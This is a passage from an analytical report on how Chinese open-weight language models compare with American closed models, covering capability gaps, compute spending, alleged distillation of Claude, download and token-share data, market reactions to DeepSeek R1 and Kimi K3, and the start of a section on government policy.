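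Users' hardware also limits what they get from open models. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months applies to models running in large data centres. At the start of September, the best closed model scored about 63 on the Intelligence Index and the best open ones scored 60. The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 40, according to Tom's Hardware. A hospital that must keep its data on site is therefore much further behind the frontier than a company that pays someone else to host Kimi K3.

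### Whether the gap is narrowing

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era of language models. They identify three eras, choose benchmarks suited to each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. This took roughly twice as long in the first era as in the second. The second era, that of reasoning models, began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which stayed ahead for 8.5 months, until DeepSeek's updated R1 matched it. They treat Claude Opus 4.5 as the start of the third era, that of agents. It stayed ahead for 4.8 months, until K2.6 matched it.

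The time an open model takes to catch up with a frontier model differs from the current gap, because the frontier moves in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the third era. At that rate, they would have released about three between Opus 4.5 and K2.6. Three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on which model counts as the start of each. Cloutier and colleagues are also cautious about benchmarks. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but their staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

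Measurements of the current gap show different trends. AISI found that open models narrowed the gap in cyber skills by several months between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's average gap in general ability grew from three months to four, though the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months. CAISI has consistently found Chinese models behind, starting with its test of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Qian points out that people in the United States have kept describing China as catching up during a year in which evaluations consistently put it months behind.

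Mozilla's figures would support the claim that China is catching up if they held. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a human. The best closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Mozilla's calculation, that length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones around July 2027.

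There are good reasons to doubt this projection. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. Small errors in the two growth rates would also move the date by a year or more, and the rankings have moved in the opposite direction since September. Cloutier and colleagues think the gap widens when a leading laboratory finds a new technique and shrinks as others work out how to copy it. This explanation fits the events of 2026 better, since the near tie in August and the wide gap in November could be parts of the same cycle.

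## How much of the catching up open weights explain

Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap by building on American open weights, copying published research, training on the outputs of closed models, making their own discoveries, or obtaining more advanced chips than the US government wanted them to have. Any mixture of these could produce the same lag in months, but the United States has different options for dealing with each. A ban on publishing weights, for example, would not slow developers who had learned from research papers or from Claude's answers.

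### A tenfold gap in computing power

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Most of this money goes into experiments, synthetic data, abandoned models and other work outside the training runs behind released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the two Chinese companies' stock-market filings to separate the two kinds of spending. The last column multiplies their figures.

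| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

In principle, imitation could make up for a tenfold gap, because a follower that knew exactly which ideas worked could skip the experiments and repeat OpenAI's final runs for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent. But MiniMax and Z.ai used 77% and 88% of their research computing on something other than final runs. MiniMax's figure would also be about 88% without its video models, one of which was expensive to train. The two companies clearly had a lot to work out for themselves, though they might have needed even more experiments without American examples to follow.

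Chinese firms may also have more chips than they used to. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert thought that their use of restricted chips, including chips in countries such as Malaysia, had grown massively over the previous six to nine months. His guest, Florian Brand, added that the delivery company Meituan had very probably trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips. Brand also pointed out that Chinese developers have far fewer users than OpenAI, so they can use a larger share of their computing power for research.

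The same month, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. If Kratsios is right, American hardware contributed a good deal to Kimi K3, and it would have done so whether or not American developers published their weights.

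### Research and talent

A shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps poorer companies more than richer ones. If one company has ten times the resources of another and both become twice as efficient, the tenfold gap remains. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese laboratories' own discoveries help the poorer companies more.

A chip shortage rewards methods that save computation, and DeepSeek has invented several. Moonshot says that K3's new architecture delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Even if that is right, the improvement would close only part of a tenfold gap, and American companies can also read the technical report Moonshot published. American companies can also run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year,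 compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for lower prices in China.

Lambert has become more inclined to think that Chinese laboratories turn money into good models more efficiently, but is not sure why. Lower pay, subsidies and education could all contribute. On a visit, Brand was struck by teams of two or three hundred researchers, mostly in their mid-twenties, who worked almost solely on making one model very good. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Colville describes meeting three senior Moonshot researchers in April, two of whom had studied at Carnegie Mellon University. Colville thought they were capable of independent innovation, but warned against concluding much from a one-hour meeting at which the company was trying to charm its visitors.

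A Moonshot engineer gave Lambert another explanation, that catching up takes fewer resources than advancing the frontier. For example, OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 closed, yet DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek had no o1 weights to copy, but it knew that the approach worked. Similarly, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked.

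Even a laboratory that understood a new model on the day of its release might need another three months to train its own, so a lag of several months is compatible with very fast copying. American companies can also copy Chinese ideas, and more easily when the Chinese models are open. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the spread of ideas alone could make up for a tenfold gap.

### The distillation accusations of February 2026

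Distillation lets a poorer company use the results of a richer one's spending. The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token estimates in the table assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

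| Company | Exchanges | What the company was after, according to Anthropic | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130 billion |

For comparison, DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected enough to improve a model noticeably, while the total DeepSeek collected is modest. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax highly valued the newest outputs.

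The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models despite its restrictions, according to Just Security.

Both companies stand to gain from tighter limits on Chinese competitors, and outsiders can't examine the account records. Anthropic's conclusion also suits its support for export controls. It argues that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that observers are therefore wrong to treat those advances as proof that the controls have failed. If Anthropic identified the three firms correctly, the number of exchanges is good evidence that they wanted Claude's answers, but it doesn't measure how much those answers improved their models.

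### The charge against Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched K3, Kratsios of the White House alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He accepted that companies may legitimately use distillation to make smaller models, but objected to using it covertly and on an industrial scale.

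Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had answered similar rumours the day before, saying that K3 was not a distilled copy and had improved mainly through original changes to its architecture (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). Huang's statement leaves room for Claude's answers to have played a smaller part. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release for reducing the returns on frontier models, also thought that distillation could not account for its performance.

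华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. But Fable was already available in the first half of June. Fortune (2026) reports that American officials briefly disrupted some foreign users' access to it days before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's release delay puts Fable's launch at about 9 June, which would have given Moonshot 37 days.

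That is too short for Fable to have influenced most of K3's training, if a large run takes about three months, but long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in a late round of fine-tuning. The dates therefore count against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but they don't rule out a contribution from it. They also have no bearing on whether older Claude models contributed.

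Users also posted screenshots in which K3 called itself Claude. A model can learn to do this from fine-tuning on Claude's answers, but also from the many AI-written texts on the web, as Denain and Wu note about similar behaviour in GLM-5. According to Colville, a more careful test by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed to data from an older Claude model, not from Fable 5.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds indirect support for the charge that K3 was trained on Claude's answers in the model's poor hacking scores. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained mostly on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking and might do much better on general tests. But K3 was also weak at mathematics, which Anthropic has no obvious reason to block. And a month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview on the same exploit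 test, so Chinese developers can evidently acquire hacking skills that closed models seldom demonstrate.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports several researchers' objection that the American government had shown no evidence. China's Commerce Ministry made the same objection in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also cited the short interval between Chinese and American releases and said that many American companies distill Chinese models. The last point has some support, since Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. It is a reason to treat both countries' firms alike, but it isn't evidence of how Moonshot trained K3.

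Greenblatt's test and Anthropic's February account are fairly consistent. Moonshot probably used answers from older Claude models, but the public evidence that it used Fable is weak.

### How much a model can learn from another's answers

After initial training, developers usually improve a language model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Claude's answers are most useful as worked examples for fine-tuning. Lambert therefore argues that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, has become less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

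The technology analyst Ben Thompson takes the opposite view, because a strong model can also grade another model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that having Fable grade them all would be slow, extremely expensive, and possibly no better than using a grader built for the purpose. Anthropic's account partly supports Thompson, since DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. But the 150,000 alleged exchanges would cover only a tiny part of a run that size.

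Even in supervised fine-tuning, the strongest model doesn't always produce the best training examples. Lambert says researchers have repeatedly used stronger models to generate new examples, trying to improve on a leading public set that came from the older model QwQ-32B. They have not found a reliable way, and nobody knows why. Brand adds that if distillation were enough, any competitor could now match K3 by training on its answers.

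Epoch AI credits distillation more than the other shortcuts. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, and distillation was one of several techniques behind this. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold computing gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

The student model also has to be large enough. On the mathematics competition AIME, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from it solved 69.7%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9%. Distilled models may do well on the skills their developers targeted and poorly on others.

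Lambert thinks samples from a closed model can save a Chinese laboratory a few months in a particular field. That is a large share of a total lag of four to eight months, at least in the coding and tool use that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly targeted.

### What private weights still protect

If rivals can train their own models on a closed model's outputs, a practice called distillation, withholding the weights protects a national lead less than it seems to. A rival needs only the fastest available route to a substitute, and distillation remains possible while the developer sells access. The criticism of commercial open releases therefore also applies, less strongly, to closed models, because their developers don't bear most of the harm if a foreign laboratory learns from the outputs they sell.

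Distillation from a model's text alone transfers much less than releasing its weights does. Someone with the weights can run and alter the model, and can train other models on its output without an account that the developer could close. They can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the finished text, and distillation originally meant training on them. Someone with only the text must collect a large amount of it, train a capable model on it and accept an incomplete copy. That training also takes chips, so export controls limit distillation too.

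Developers can make distillation harder by limiting who uses their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But this costs them sales and deprives domestic users of the model.

### Meta's pause as a test

Meta's retreat from open weights provides a rough test of whether Chinese developers still needed American releases. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and published no open successor until August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model.

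Chinese open models kept improving. In November 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking and reported that it scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions on many subjects, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5 (The Star, *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate*, 2025). DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 followed between April and July 2026.

The lag between Chinese and American models is a better measure of dependence on Meta than Chinese improvement alone, because American models were improving too. If Chinese models had stopped improving when Meta stopped publishing, they would have fallen another 16 months behind. Instead, their lag in hacking skills shrank, and their lag in general ability remained a matter of months. This is good evidence that Chinese developers did not depend heavily on new releases from Meta.

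If Chinese progress depended slightly on new Llama models, the effect would be hard to detect. If losing those models had slowed progress by a tenth, the lag would have grown by about 1.6 months over the pause. That is less than the difference between CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of the lag for the same spring.

OpenAI released gpt-oss and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 during the pause, so the test covers Meta's releases, not American open weights in general. But none of these models was at the frontier, so they probably did not offer everything a leading American open model could have.

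Chinese laboratories could also study one another's designs, whatever Meta did, and DeepSeek had published V3 and R1 shortly before the pause began. At least some of the alleged distillation of Claude took place during the pause, and access to chips probably improved. If these sources of help made up for the loss of Llama, Chinese developers had found substitutes for American weights but still depended on American technology.

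The timing of the pause weakens the test further. Meta stopped after Llama 4 had disappointed and its models no longer led China's own, so Chinese developers had little to lose. A better test would need an American company to publish frontier models for a while and then stop. Meta's absence may also have helped Chinese firms, because developers who wanted a strong open model had fewer American ones to choose from.

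American developers have been in the opposite position, with stronger Chinese weights to download and better access to chips. Lambert reports that people training open models in the United States have found the Chinese ones hard to beat, and the best American open models still trailed China's in October 2026. Many of the American companies are new to this work, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that downloading a rival's model gives a company a better model to use much faster than it improves the company's ability to build one.

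Meta's pause in publishing also doesn't show how much Llama helped Chinese developers in 2023 and 2024, because Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek had already used Llama's design in their first models and their engineers kept what they had learned. Suppose this saved each of them three months in 2023. A laboratory that mostly builds on its own earlier work could still be three months further ahead today than it would have been without Llama. But if it mostly copies the current frontier models, the saving has probably faded, because its lag depends on how quickly it can understand and train the next model.

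The second possibility seems more likely. If a laboratory had a tenth of the computing power and relied on its own past work, it would probably fall further behind every year, but Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant time.

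## Usage data and market reactions

Since the summer of 2025, Chinese open-weight language models have been downloaded more than American ones, although China's best models still trail at the frontier. Analysts have also measured adoption by the number of models built from the released weights, the amount of text processed and the revenue earned. China's share is more than half on some of these measures and very small on others.

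### Downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. In the last year of that period, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American models for 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. The team, which included researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, counted at most one download per user per day. They also excluded downloads of models that were more than a year old at the time, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

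Individuals and online communities accounted for another 58% of downloads. Many of them repackage companies' models, for example by compressing them to run on a laptop. If such a group uploads a compressed copy of Qwen, downloads of that copy count towards the group's share, not China's.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked only about 1,500 leading language models and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones at the end of July 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Two other counts by Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) and Hugging Face (2026) fall between these results.

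| Count | What it covers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all kinds less than a year old, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% |
| Hugging Face | The year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | The most popular recent models, 2025 | Over 45% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

The first and last rows differ less than they appear to. Among Chinese and American models alone, China's share is 52% in the first row and 61% in the last. Most of the disagreement between the rows comes from how they treat all other models.

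All these counts favour small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models attract users because they are cheap to run, but programmers also use them in automated tests, which may inflate the counts by downloading the same file repeatedly. A company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one download. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

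Alibaba itself reported the largest figure, more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. The rate may have risen since, but Alibaba probably also counts kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out. Rai's figures for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million) are Hugging Face's counts for 2026, so they may not be comparable with Alibaba's.

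To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of a competitor:

relative adoption = downloads after *t* days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after *t* days

Qwen3.5-4B scored 7 because it had 166,000 downloads in its first week, about seven times the roughly 24,000 of the tenth-ranked model of its size. American models do much better on this measure. The larger gpt-oss model scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 stayed below 1. American firms have published few strong open models, but developers have adopted some of them very quickly.

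### Derivative models

Making a derivative of a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives are better evidence that people are building on the model. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can tag the model they started from. Using these tags, Lambert and Brand calculated that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's February figure may be unusual because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but its share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

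The total number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. The ratio it gave for Meta's models implies about 58,000. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives that month. Lambert and Brand avoid some of this inflation by excluding repackaged copies and models with five or fewer downloads.

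A download for a student's weekend experiment can count as much as one for a product with a million users. Downloads are also hard to assign to a country when a model combines Chinese and American technology. DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. Lambert and Brand count those downloads as Chinese, although the weights came from Meta.

### Tokens on one marketplace

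Token counts measure use more directly than downloads do. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards developers' requests to hundreds of models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank estimated OpenRouter's weekly traffic at three dates. The last column covers only closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

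| Week beginning | All tokens | Four American firms' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The American firms lost most of their share in six months, although their traffic almost tripled. Estimates of the Chinese share were near 60% by August 2026, which is plausible because Taboga's figures leave 77% for Chinese models, American open models and all others. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the market, put the share of open-weight models from all countries at 69%.

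Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models had 73% of open-model tokens in January 2026, up from 3% about 14 months earlier. Their data, from OpenRouter, covered only the ten most-used open models each month and excluded closed models.

News reports sometimes present usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, as global usage. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* was based on a study of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025. That traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the companies' own apps, as well as businesses that buy access directly. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter as a source but rejected it because its users are not typical and its figures overrepresent models that developers can't easily get elsewhere.

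Measuring usage in tokens also overstates the use of wordy models. On one set of tests, Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens, while the median model produced 63 million. A developer who switched from a typical model to K3 could therefore generate about twice as many tokens for the same work, which would raise the Chinese token count.

### Revenue

A study cited by Taboga found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. At those prices, closed models would have received 97% of the spending. Longpre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that closed models received 95% of revenue.

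Token shares have changed a lot since then, but revenue shares have probably changed less. If closed models now handle 31% of tokens, as Tunguz's figures imply, and the average prices of closed and open models haven't changed, closed models still receive 78% of spending. Their share may be lower because Moonshot charges much more for K3 than Chinese firms used to charge. It may be higher if app subscriptions are included, since American companies have the most subscribers.

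Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million by June 2026, about 6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing alone in 2024. Chinese developers have won a large share of use partly by charging low prices, so their lead in adoption has not yet brought in enough revenue to fund research on an American scale.

### Models in scientific papers

Researchers usually name the models they use, so we can see who chooses Chinese ones. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and trained classifiers to separate papers whose authors used a language model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

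About 40% of the papers relied on a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. These papers are the best evidence of researchers' preferences, because comparing ten models does not show which one a researcher prefers. GPT's share of the single-family papers fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while Qwen's reached 22%. Llama's peaked at 12% in 2025 and then fell to 9%.

Much of Qwen's growth came from China. The table gives Dunivin's estimates for single-family papers in 2026, adjusted for differences between research fields. The last column is the remainder.

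| Authors | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one first or last author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Outside China, researchers who chose one open model were still twice as likely to pick a non-Chinese one. But Chinese models' share of this group has grown about thirtyfold from 0.3% in 2023. Papers involving Chinese institutions also used closed models almost half the time, and most of those models were presumably American.

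These estimates depend on knowing where the authors work. Dunivin had that information for 77% of single-family papers overall, but for only 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The estimates therefore probably understate the use of Chinese models in at least one of the two groups. Papers also appear months after the work, so the data capture little use of the newest models.

A second study, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), found less difference between the two countries. It searched the titles and abstracts of preprints (papers posted before formal publication) for the names of five model families. American and Chinese academics named Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Among 46 companies that publish AI research, each country's firms named their own country's models somewhat more often.

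The two results are compatible. Papers tend to name a model in the abstract when they are about that model, and researchers everywhere now test Qwen. Dunivin found Qwen in 62% of papers that used several model families, close to GPT's 65%. Using only Qwen is a stronger commitment, and researchers in China do this far more often than those elsewhere.

Jin and colleagues found many American patents that mention Llama, ChatGPT or Claude, but almost none that mention Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them in legal documents. If so, patents understate the models' commercial role. Timing may also explain some of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most of those available by mid-2026 were filed before DeepSeek R1 made Chinese models famous.

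The same team tracked how often programmers copied model repositories on GitHub. Copying of DeepSeek's and Meta's models began at a similar pace in both countries, then continued for longer in China. This is weak evidence, because the team inferred the country from the time of day and assigned the first 18 hours of each day to China, which would have counted many European programmers as Chinese.

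### Products built on Chinese weights

Some companies and governments outside China now depend on Chinese models, though to very different degrees. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, built its Rakuten AI 3.0 model on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national language model, Sea-Lion, has a version based on Qwen. Chinese companies spent a great deal of money training DeepSeek V3 and Qwen.

American firms use Chinese open-weight models mostly to save money, and the savings are large enough that customers will put up with the trouble of switching. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars. Taboga also cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

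News reports about firms "using Chinese AI" often leave out where the model runs. If Lindy used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could raise the price or close the account. If it used an American host, an American company would receive the payments, and the customers' data would not have to go to China.

Inkling depends least on China. Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's early training data, but it trained its own weights and needs nothing more from Moonshot. Counts of downloads and derivatives would include almost none of this kind of help.

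### How markets reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices are another way to judge what Chinese releases cost American firms. Taboga compared closing prices before and after investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but prices fell mainly between 24 and 27 January, after independent analyses had circulated. For K3, the comparison runs from 15 to 17 July 2026.

| Shares or index | After R1 | After K3 |
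|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not available | −35.1% |

The overall falls were nearly identical, but they affected different companies. Taboga attributes this to R1 changing investors' view of how much computing AI needs. DeepSeek had put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while outside estimates for the largest Llama 3.1 model were about $170 million. If good models were that cheap, the world might need fewer chips. K3 came with no such claim but added another supplier of near-frontier models, which was worst for companies with a similar product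 and little else to sell.

Z.ai and MiniMax fit that description. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they have other businesses, and their shares fell only slightly or rose. Futures contracts linked to OpenAI fell by 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic by 1.8%, though these trade on cryptocurrency exchanges where a few buyers can move the price.

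If Taboga is right, a Chinese firm's release hurt other Chinese firms more than it hurt American ones. Critics once accused Meta of harming its domestic competitors in the same way. If the Chinese government cares about its AI industry as a whole, it would have to weigh Moonshot's gain against Z.ai's loss.

This evidence is limited because Taboga did not try to separate the effects of the releases from other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. The windows were based on market commentary about when prices fell, so a fall in each was partly guaranteed. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax had listed shares in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have lowered their share prices just as much.

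The prices of the two models support Taboga's distinction between them. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60, 27 times as much. K3 cost $15, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the actual saving is smaller because K3 uses so many tokens. The next table shows the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and how fast each model produced text.

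| Model | Cost of running the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $640 | 52 |

K3 was 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol but half as fast, and somewhat weaker models cost far less than either. Taboga concludes that K3 had no clear cost advantage. That seems right for a programmer waiting for an answer, but a company running jobs overnight might accept the slower speed to save 29%. The speed figure also dates from K3's launch, when Moonshot was short of computing power. Outside developers later made K3 much faster.

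Investors' fear after R1 was mistaken, or at least premature. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper models led people to use more AI. On OpenRouter, the four American firms' closed models processed almost 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025.

### What an adoption lead is worth

A country that leads in open-weight models can't cut off existing users, because they can keep their copies forever. It has less leverage than a country that can refuse to sell the chips it leads in. Closed models also give their home country more leverage than open ones, as the brief ban on overseas access to Claude Fable 5 showed. The ban probably made downloadable models more attractive because users can't lose access to their copies, which also makes it hard for a country to use these models to pressure others.

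China's influence therefore depends on users wanting the next version, and so far they have not been loyal. Llama had 37% of the tokens among leading open models on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August no Llama model was in the monthly top ten. DeepSeek's share fell from 76% in June 2025 to 31% in January 2026, when a Xiaomi model released the month before had 27%. Hugging Face cites research in which interest in an open model lasted about six weeks on average, and says that developers who stop improving their models lose ground quickly.

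Switching between open models is easy partly because common tools such as vLLM run models from many developers. A company that has fine-tuned one model has to repeat the training on a new one, but it can reuse its data. Closed products retain customers better. Taboga lists what a customer would have to rebuild after leaving one, including saved conversations, links to other software, access permissions and tests written around the model's behavior.

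A model family's share of new derivatives seems to last longer than its share of tokens. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, after a year with few releases from Meta. Old models also stay in use where they work well enough. One 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 152 million downloads by May 2026, more than any other model of its size. However, these users bring Meta little income and don't need its next model.

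A developer can still make money from adoption if it sells something else, as Alibaba does by offering Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa. If the developer has no cloud business, others may take the profit. Taboga recalls that Amazon built a large business on open-source databases it did not own. Moonshot is trying to avoid this outcome by demanding a share of large hosts' revenue.

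USCC expects an adoption lead to improve the next generation of models, which would make the lead worth more. Jin and colleagues offer some evidence on this from the scores of 1,981 models up to March 2025. In every size class, the best versions fine-tuned by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the original developers' own. This advantage shrank as models grew. Some of the advantage is luck, since the best of 200 attempts will usually score well on a test. If the pattern holds, outside fine-tuning helps China most with the small models that factories and phones use, and least with frontier models.

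Users' lack of loyalty to any one open model also limits what the United States has lost. By spring 2026, less than a year after OpenAI released gpt-oss, OpenAI's handful of open models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's models combined. An American firm with a good enough model can apparently win back open-model users within months, whereas a lost lead in chips or research would take much longer to recover.

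## What governments have done, and the case on each side

No US federal law stops a company from publishing a model's weights. Congress has considered giving the government the power to block such releases, but officials have mostly chosen to watch open models or encourage them. Chinese firms now publish the strongest open models, and in October 2026 China's government proposed requiring export licences for some of them.

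| Measure | Date | Effect on published weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act (US) | May 2024 | Would have allowed export licensing | Lapsed in January 2025 |
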